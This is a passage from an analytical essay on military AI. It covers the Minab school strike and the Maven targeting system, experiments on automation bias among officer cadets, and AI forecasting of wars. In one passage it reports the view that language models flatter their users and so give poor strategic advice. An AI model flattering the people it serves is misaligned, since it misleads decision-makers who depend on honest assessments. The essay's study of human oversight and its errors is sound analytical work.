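
American newspapers in March often reported at least 175 deaths. The later, more detailed counts are lower and differ from each other by only one death. Zand doubted the early figures because they came only from the Iranian government. The UN mission's count partly addresses that objection.

### Who has investigated, and what they found

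According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran and suggested on 9 March that it might have its own Tomahawks. In a preliminary inquiry that month, US investigators attributed the strike to a targeting mistake. Centcom had used old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and the investigators did not yet know how the data had reached Centcom or why nobody had verified it.

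A general from outside Centcom then led a full investigation ordered by Cooper. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to delay publication until after the congressional elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days might not start for a long time.

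Until the report appears, the fullest account is that of the anonymous officials. They described an accumulation of small failures:

- An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database for targeting.
- The site kept its old classification as a Guard facility and went into Maven with the other candidates. It came out among the recommended targets for the first day.
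- Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why they expected this.
- Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut those teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one.

Such a review had become routine but was not compulsory. The officials were unsure whether it would have raised doubts about the school. Commanders had also decided to leave the civilian-harm staff out of the planning, so even a larger team might not have seen the file.

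The capacity formula gives a rough measure of the cut's effect. One person working without a break for 48 hours could have spent less than three minutes on each of the first 1,000 targets. Ten people could have spent almost half an hour on each, long enough to look at a recent image and a map.

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran published a separate legal assessment on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission made the same finding about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, and that the mission's report is not binding. The mission wrote to the US government three times and got no reply, according to Shalev, so its findings rest on evidence from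 outside the US targeting process.

### Did AI cause the error?

There is no published evidence that AI created the false record. People had classified the site years earlier, probably correctly at the time, and others failed to update the classification. In March, Albergotti concluded from this that the early suspicion of AI had been wrong and that AI would have been unlikely to make such a mistake.

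In September, officials inside the inquiry agreed that the data were old, but they also counted over-reliance on the AI in Maven among the causes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had warned of this automation bias. An AI system can therefore contribute to an error it did not originate.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. If so, Palantir and the government could each reasonably believe that checking the age of the data was the other's job.

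No public source establishes whether an algorithm or an officer moved the site up to the first day's list, whether Claude summarised any document about it, or what the final reviewers saw on their screens. Centcom refused in March to discuss whether AI had played a role. The answers could change the assessment a good deal. For example, the AI's part would be larger if a model ranked the site highly because it stood beside a missile unit's quarters than if Maven only displayed an old entry.

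Albergotti's other conclusion, that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, is untested. Software that compares satellite images might well have detected the new walls. But according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are for a different task, so they don't refute Albergotti's conclusion, but they give little reason for confidence in it.

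After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for facts that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Its rates of missed anomalies and false alarms have not become public.

### How an old record gets through a fast process

Many people work on a target, including analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, but most of their checks rely on its original classification. If a building is classified as a naval facility, a lawyer considers whether attacking it is proportionate, a weapons officer chooses a missile that will destroy it, and the launch crew confirms the coordinates. At Minab, all of them could have done their jobs correctly and still attacked the school.

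An invented example shows why the number of reviewers can mislead. Suppose ten sites on a list of 1,000 have become civilian, and three people review each site. If each reviewer independently catches 80 per cent of such errors, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, and the force will probably attack none of the ten sites. If all three rely on the same outdated record, they miss all ten errors and the force attacks all ten sites.

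Target lists also become less accurate if nobody updates them. If 2 per cent of sites change their use each year (again an invented rate), a one-year-old list is wrong about 2 per cent of them and a ten-year-old list is wrong about 18 per cent. Speed doesn't change those percentages, but it lets a force attack much of the list in one day, before an early mistake can prompt a review of the rest. In a slower campaign, a strike on a school on the first day might have led someone to check the images of the second day's targets.

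Software can make this worse, because an entry from 2013 and one from last week can look the same on a shared map unless the display shows their dates.

Evidence that would have corrected the Minab record existed in several places.

| Evidence that the building was a school | Where it was | What a reviewer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing walls and a separate entrance | Commercial satellite images, by 2017 | A recent image next to one from before the wall |
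| Football pitch and play markings | A satellite image from 2018 | Time to ask what the building was for |
| An analyst's remarks on the changes | A separate intelligence system, from 2019 | A link between that system and the targeting database |
| The school's name and location | Online maps, a business listing and the school's website | An internet search for the place |

According to Albergotti, reviewers with outdated information and no older image for comparison had little reason to doubt the target. A useful check therefore has to happen even when nobody suspects an error. A force could require it for every target whose record is older than, say, a year, and block the strike until somebody has done it. The reviewer would also need the authority to remove one building from an attack on a compound.

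At half an hour per site, such a check of 1,000 sites would take 500 hours of work, or ten hours for 50 analysts. Comparing images would also produce many false alarms, because most sites change in some way over ten years and few of the changes involve a school. If half the sites showed new construction and each of those took another hour to resolve, the same analysts would need ten more hours.

Twenty hours is a long time for a crew under missile attack, but the United States chose the day this war began. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the aim was to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. That is a real reason to attack many targets at once and keep the date secret, but a weaker reason to skip the checks, which analysts could have done in the preceding weeks. A strike on a fixed building whose status was in doubt could also have waited until the second day.

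Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, describes a similar problem in O'Connor's article. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies current tasks "can speed up that type of error". He also says that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so don't get them. Palantir's addition to Maven after the strike fits his complaint.

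#### The Washington hearing

On 16 September 2026, the day before the UN mission published its findings, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions. They warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

An officer approves a target in seconds by accepting it, but to authenticate it, someone has to obtain evidence that the place is still what the record claims, and how long this takes depends on the evidence. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and nothing published about Minab suggests that anybody broke that rule. Defense One argued as early as March that the strike showed Maven moving targets along faster than people could validate the steps. That is plausible, but even with unlimited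 time, reviewers might have missed the 2019 note because it was in a system that the targeting database did not draw on.

### Did speed bring strategic success?

Cooper argues that the campaign succeeded because the US achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours and American interests. He also told Congress that the campaign had set back Iran's defence industry by 90 per cent. Both claims come from the campaign's commander, but thousands of strikes on military sites must have done serious damage.

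The opening assault failed in its most immediate purpose, to prevent a response. According to an Army report that CBS News obtained and described in *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, Iran's retaliation in the first hours was "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II". US and allied forces intercepted most of it, but on 1 March an undetected drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. The retaliation might have been even heavier if the US had struck fewer targets.

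In July, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Israel's air force had also run short of targets in Gaza. A force that works through its list faster runs out of targets sooner, and then has to find less valuable ones, strike old ones again or change its strategy.

The war was still going on nearly nine months after it began. O'Connor describes an Iran led by Khamenei's son that was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. Turse (2026) had concluded in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. In August, the strategist John Arquilla (2026) argued in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic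 air power had failed again, even with the help of AI.

Defenders of the technology say this is the wrong test. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Brennan thinks the war showed the operational value of AI. Her main reservation is that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. In the defenders' view, Maven found and prioritised targets as intended, and politicians were responsible for choosing the war aims.

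That is a fair defence of the software, but a less convincing one of what leaders had promised. Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in January to secure a new era of US dominance, and in March Cooper said AI helped leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Feldstein believes leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and the course of the war supports him. The systems could raise the number of strikes, but they were not built to determine whether more strikes would make Iran give in or reopen the strait.

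AI may have had little to do with the failure. O'Connor himself points out that American commanders also ran short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, and that overwhelming firepower did not produce decisive results in Vietnam or Iraq. Nobody can test whether the war would have gone better or worse with slower planning.

Some critics suspect that AI also gave bad strategic advice. Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, reports an unnamed diplomat's view that the US underestimated Iran's resilience and overestimated the chance of regime change. Marcus suggests that language models are poor at strategy because they lack a robust model of the world, cope badly with new situations and tend to flatter their users. Those are reasonable grounds for not using them for strategy, but the diplomat only presumed that Washington had used them for it. The confirmed uses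 are in intelligence, targeting and warnings to aircrews.

In September CNN reported that AI-generated intelligence had led the US to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Before the mistake was discovered, the US had moved forces to make the ship submit to an inspection, and one source thought the episode had nearly started a war. This account comes from Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article. The summary doesn't identify the system or explain how it went wrong. If the report is accurate, the false assessment brought the US closer to a conflict with China than any of the 13,000 strikes is known to have done.

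## How officer cadets respond to machine advice

An experiment can record what the machine advised, what the reviewer decided and what was true, which nobody outside the military can compare in the wartime cases. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022.

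### The aircraft task

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then completed ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft. A careful person could still work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but in the five harder ones the picture completely hid one of the three features, so nobody could be sure.

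Each participant answered first and then received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The participant could then keep or change their answer. The on-screen text described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task and others as still in training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. In about one in nine rounds, the team was unreachable and the first answer stood.

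### How often wrong advice succeeded

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often people changed their answer to match wrong AI advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets did this in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

The paper's regression analysis gives higher figures for the same mistake, 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. It includes only the rounds with wrong advice, whereas the 516 and 1,592 rounds appear to be all the easier rounds with AI advice, and in about half of those the advice was right. Halving the number of rounds roughly doubles the rates, to 7.8 per cent (20 out of 258) and 18.0 per cent (143 out of 796). The small remaining difference probably comes from missing answers and from the adjustments for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust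 in AI.

The regression figures are more useful for judging human oversight, because they measure how often wrong advice from a machine misleads the person checking it. They are probably still too low, because some people had already given the same wrong answer as the AI before they saw its advice and so had nothing to change. During practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the timed rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about 10 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35 per cent.

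A score of 52 per cent on a choice between two answers is close to chance. Someone who cannot tell whether an aircraft is hostile may reasonably follow the advice of a system that might be right, so part of the public's "automation bias" may have been a sensible response to ignorance. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

The size of the cadets' advantage is also uncertain because they followed wrong advice only 20 times. In the regression, their odds of doing so were about 60 per cent lower than the public's, with a plausible range of about 20 to 80 per cent.

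#### Tested or untested, human or machine

Cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and in 4.6 per cent with one still in training. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 per cent) or a human (6.1 per cent). In the public sample, neither the testing nor the type of adviser had a significant effect. (The paper's summary tables show more switching overall, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, and the text does not explain the gap. The cadets switch less by either measure.)

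Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description they read on the screen, but the experiment cannot show that their trust matched the adviser's accuracy. Because the researchers set the accuracy at random, a "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as an untested one. A cadet who believed the description was relying on a false assurance, much as an officer might rely on a supplier's claim about its software. The cadets received feedback only during practice, so they had no good way to discover that the assurance was false.

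### The doubtful figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the analysed rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from following bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The published counts suggest that the people recorded as rejecting the AI's advice include many who agreed with it. The researchers counted someone as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, received the same identification from the AI and kept the answer would therefore count as rejecting correct advice.

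According to the paper, the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would exclude such cases. However, the paper analyses 516 rounds, which is too many for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the expected number of rounds with AI advice of any kind is only about 524.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
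| Easier rounds with AI advice (published) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the advice was correct (estimate: half) | 258 | 796 |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion (published) | 229 | 718 |
| Wrong first answers before correct advice (estimate from practice scores) | 59 | 382 |

Cadets could disagree with correct advice only when their first answer was wrong. The 229 rounds counted as rejections could all be real only if first answers were wrong in about nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, though guessing would get half of them right. At the cadets' practice accuracy, about 59 first answers would have been wrong, so in at least 170 of the 229 rounds the cadets would have kept a first answer that was already correct.

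By the same estimate, real rejections made up at most 11 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 24 per cent of the public's. People may still have rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, but the claim that cadets were as averse to algorithms as everyone else looks poorly supported. Kahn and colleagues predicted that the cadets would be less averse, and may have been right. A recount that separates agreement from disagreement would settle the question.

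Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine. That caveat applies only to people who disagreed with the AI, and many of those counted here probably did not. Under the same rule, a person who made the same mistake as the AI and stuck to it would count as having correctly rejected wrong advice.

### Why did the cadets do better?

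Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI protected the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its students about working with AI. The cadets scored 0.41 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the public. They were both more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers than the public. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

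The idea that a little knowledge can be worse than none comes from the earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

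This curve shows who follows a machine's advice, not who makes mistakes because of it, since Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly. The experiment gives some evidence that the public judges humans and machines by different standards. People followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested AI, but they followed the AI more often when both were still in training.

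In the West Point regression, neither AI background nor trust in AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. Something else may therefore explain the cadets' advantage over the public sample, and the two groups differ in many other ways. The academy selects its students, and all of them study in the United States, whereas the public sample comes from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample. AI tools also spread widely in the three years between the two surveys.

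The cadets were also volunteers. Of 529 students invited from a compulsory course in international relations, 236 completed the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. Those who took part may have been more careful or more interested than the rest. A fairer test would compare cadets at the start and end of their training, or give the training to a randomly chosen half of them.

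The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody was tired, afraid or under fire like the crew of the Vincennes. It also measured only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Participants in the aircraft task could correct an answer only after receiving advice, so the task could not produce errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Omission errors matter in cases like the Minab school, where some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

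### Decisions to shoot

Recognising an aircraft is one part of a targeting decision. When other researchers asked military personnel to decide whether to attack, the participants did not readily defer to AI either.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an experiment with 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet operated a simulated remote gun and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers. The rules allowed the cadet to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those object recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong.

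The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly. In one set of clips, the object in the stranger's hand mattered far more. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that in the clearer footage cadets were right about nine times in ten when the stranger held a rifle, but only about three times in ten when the stranger held a camera, so they often shot someone who posed no threat.

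An accurate "camera" label could have helped them, although the analysis does not test its effect in those clips separately. Ignoring AI may therefore have been as harmful in this experiment as trusting it too much would have been. But Dobos and colleagues think some cadets may have ignored the labels altogether because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. The experiment also included fewer than 1,000 decisions in total, so it could have failed to detect a moderate effect.

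*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports a larger study, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author of the study, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when many civilians were at risk. He found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

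These results seem to conflict with the accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza. Both could be true, because an experiment isolates a person's own attitude from orders and workload. A participant who rejects a strike in a survey does not have to explain a missed quota to a superior. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, harm can follow even when no individual operator is biased. The experiments therefore give some reason to doubt that soldiers naturally defer to machines, but they cannot rule out that commanders make them defer.

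#### What senior officers say they trust

Senior officers, unlike the cadets, influence how the military tests and adopts AI systems. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated a series of scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war. Features such as the technology's purpose, precision and degree of human control varied at random, which let Lushenko estimate how each affected trust.

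On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control and when it was regulated internationally. Like the cadets, they cared about how well a system performs, which is encouraging if the military gives them accurate information about its performance.

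The scenarios stated the system's precision and even the number of civilian casualties, whereas an officer using Maven has no published error rates to consult. The survey question concerned a military technology that could be a ground, air or space system, and one of its uses was to carry out strikes, but Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions. An officer might trust an accurate weapon and still doubt a program that recommends whether to escalate a crisis. The survey also recorded what officers said about trust and did not test whether they would catch a mistake.

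### Training, explanations and answering first

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend reducing automation bias through training, design and procedures. They draw on accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence. Accidents can show where people relied too much on a machine, but not how many errors a remedy would prevent. None of the military experiments described here randomly assigned some participants to training and then counted their mistakes.

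The best evidence on explanations comes from the Israeli study, where the gap between participants' approval of AI-based and human-based strikes disappeared when they received more detailed information. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, explanations also encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations.

Approving more strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes are justified. For example, if a system made 100 recommendations, 80 of them sound, and an explanation raised approval of both sound and unsound ones from 60 to 75 per cent, reviewers would approve 12 more sound strikes and three more unsound ones. The explanation would have reduced algorithm aversion without making reviewers better at spotting errors. To show that oversight has improved, an experiment has to include recommendations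 the researchers know to be wrong and measure whether reviewers reject more of them.

In a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Romeo and Conti found that explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. They consider the most effective designs to be those that make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

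The aircraft task already included one such safeguard, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. This probably helped people notice when the advice differed from their own answer, and it may be one reason why so few cadets followed wrong advice. But no group saw the advice before answering, so the experiment cannot show how much the order mattered. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants the recommendation together with the picture and the other half only after they had answered, and giving both groups the same share of wrong advice.

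Targeting systems usually reverse this order, because the reviewer opens a file after the software has nominated someone or something. To copy the safeguard, a headquarters could hide the score and the proposed classification until the reviewer has recorded a judgement from the original evidence. It would also have to mix in files that the software had not nominated, or the reviewer could guess the recommendation from receiving the file. Adding one such file for every nominated one would double the number of files to review, and each would take longer than a glance at a score.

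## Forecasting wars and crises with AI

Two kinds of AI now forecast whether war will break out: statistical models that learn from records of past violence, and language models that search the news and give a probability. Officials can't recheck a forecast the way a cadet who doubts a machine's advice about an aircraft can look at the picture again, so they have to judge it mainly by the forecaster's earlier record.

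### Models that learn from past violence

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS) is a public statistical model run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, it predicts, up to 36 months ahead, how many people will die each month in fighting that involves a state. It makes these predictions for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of land 55 kilometres across. OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government, reports that ViEWS is trained on more than 30 years of data on over 250 variables. It combines many smaller models that use different groups of variables, such as a country's conflict history.

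Most places are at peace in most months, so a model can do well by predicting that nothing will change. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes data in which 87 per cent of country-months had no conflict deaths, as did 99 per cent of months in the smaller grid squares. In an earlier contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most entries did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of violence in places that had been peaceful, where a warning would be most useful.

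A single predicted death toll can also obscure the risk of a much higher one. An average of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60 per cent chance of two deaths or a 1 per cent chance of 120. Hegre and colleagues therefore invited teams to forecast the probabilities of a range of death tolls for the year starting in July 2024. The teams used data that ended in April, a delay that matters less for planning aid than for responding to a crisis that develops over days.

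False alarms occur even where violence is already under way. According to *The geometry of conflict* (2026), the ViEWS model predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares along the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. Only seven squares reached that level, so at least 12 of the predictions were wrong. The ViEWS forecast looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted that level of deaths in eight squares. This single example doesn't establish either model's usual error rate.

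### Language models that search the news

A language-model forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through the research in stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from the company Cassi AI. The system splits the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number.

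The forecasting website Metaculus publishes the instructions it gives its own bots. The model receives the question, the exact criteria for a "yes" and a summary of the news. Before giving a probability, it must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also reminds the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

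Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a forecast from a group of top human forecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, whereas an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A ministry could therefore get estimates for dozens of possible crises in the time it used to spend on one, but its staff would still have to read them and decide which to believe.

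### What governments are known to use

The public evidence is better for statistical models. Hegre and colleagues write that governments and bodies such as the UN are building early-warning systems or including forecasts from systems like ViEWS in the dashboards they use to make decisions. ESCWA, the UN commission for Western Asia, has its own version of ViEWS and cautions in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that it is "not the only approach to early warning". When PRIO published forecasts of the deadliest conflicts of 2026, Håvard Hegre suggested using them to decide where to direct attention and resources. He also noted that diplomacy and outside intervention can change a conflict's course.

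There is little public evidence about the use of language models to forecast wars and crises. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, but that doesn't establish that ministers relied on one of its forecasts in a crisis.

### How to score a probability

Researchers usually grade these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

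Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance of a ceasefire scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. *ForecastBench* (2024) explains that always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25, and that the rule rewards forecasters for stating their true beliefs.

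The score is a weak measure of how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose war breaks out in 1 per cent of months. A forecaster who always says 1 per cent scores 0.0001 in each quiet month and 0.9801 in each month with a war, for an average of about 0.01. That looks excellent next to 0.25, even though the forecaster gave no warning of any war.

Tests of AI forecasters include questions about crises. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) quotes one on whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Because disasters are rare, a model could score almost perfectly on many such questions just by assigning them a low probability.

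### What an alarm is worth

Alarms about war, like those about the launchers among the trucks, can be mostly false even when the detector is good. Bayes' rule gives the chance of an event once the alarm has sounded:

chance of war after an alarm = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ share of all months with an alarm

Suppose the monthly base rate is again 1 per cent. The system raises an alarm before 90 per cent of wars and in 5 per cent of the months when no war follows. The table shows what would happen over 10,000 months, counting each country's months separately.

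| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War breaks out | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No war | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 come before a war, so the chance of war after an alarm is about 15 per cent. The 90 per cent detection rate is the share of wars that the system warns of. Someone who confuses the two will think war is about six times as likely as it is. The chance after an alarm is even lower for rarer events, falling below 2 per cent when the base rate is one in a thousand.

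A leader still shouldn't ignore the alarm, because the risk has risen from 1 per cent to 15. That justifies modest, reversible precautions. Officials can ask what triggered the alarm, look for evidence of a different kind, contact the other government, update evacuation plans and move exposed troops to shelter. As a rough rule, a precaution is worth taking if its expense and disruption amount to less than 15 per cent of the harm it would prevent. Since the alarm concerns the coming month, staff usually have days for these checks, unlike a crew facing a missile.

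The leader should not attack first, or mobilise in a way that the other side could mistake for preparing an attack. A government that attacked after every alarm would pre-empt 90 wars, but would also start 495 that nobody else was about to begin. Staff might also stop reading the alarms after a few quiet months, because a ministry that monitored 100 countries would get about six a month, and on average less than one of them would be correct.

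The Brier score barely reflects the value of such a system. If its operators forecast a 15 per cent chance of war after an alarm and 0.1 per cent otherwise, they score about 0.0086, only slightly better than the 0.0099 of a forecaster who always says 1 per cent. If they instead treat war as certain after every alarm and impossible otherwise, they score about 0.05, five times worse than never warning of war. A government buying a warning system therefore needs to know its detection and false-alarm rates for new wars as well as its average score. It also needs evidence that the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that war follows about 15 per cent of the time when the forecast is 15 per cent.

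### AI against expert forecasters

AI forecasters have improved quickly on general questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records. Half its questions are "market" questions from forecasting sites, and half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from statistical series such as share prices and the ACLED records of political violence.

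The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters were 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best models and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. By July 2026, several AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

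In early 2026, Metaculus tested a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of bots on 99 questions. The bot team scored −1.25, with a plausible range of −4.87 to 2.37, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the bots did worse. A year earlier, the score was −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still did better individually than every bot.

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hundreds of entrants forecast such things as whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centres and what Brent crude oil would cost. They earned points for how close their forecasts were to the outcome and how long the forecasts stayed close, but the press account gives only the entrants' rankings, not their scores.

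| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, April 2026 | Market | Superforecasters 80.3, best AI 75.8 |
| ForecastBench, August 2026 | Market | Superforecasters 75.6, Cassi AI 76.6 |
| Metaculus teams, early 2026 | Yes or no (63 questions) | Bots −2.51 |
| Metaculus teams, early 2026 | Multiple choice (9 questions) | Bots −5.02 |
| Metaculus teams, early 2026 | Numbers on a continuous scale (21 questions) | Bots +3.47 |
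| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Mixed | AI first, second and fifth; humans third and fourth |

The ForecastBench figures in the table use an index derived from the Brier score. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 50. The April figures come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), and the August figures come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the published data. The superforecasters' score fell between the two dates although they made no new forecasts. Dominus attributes the fall to a change in the average difficulty of the questions, which is the index's reference point.

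Those human forecasts date from July 2024, and Good Judgment objects to comparing them with AI systems that keep improving. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams normally do better, and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

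The Cup is also an imperfect test, because it doesn't necessarily attract the best human forecasters and covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Still, two separate tests put AI close to expert level, so it is hard to argue that these systems merely guess.

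### Surprise attacks, secret plans and false signals

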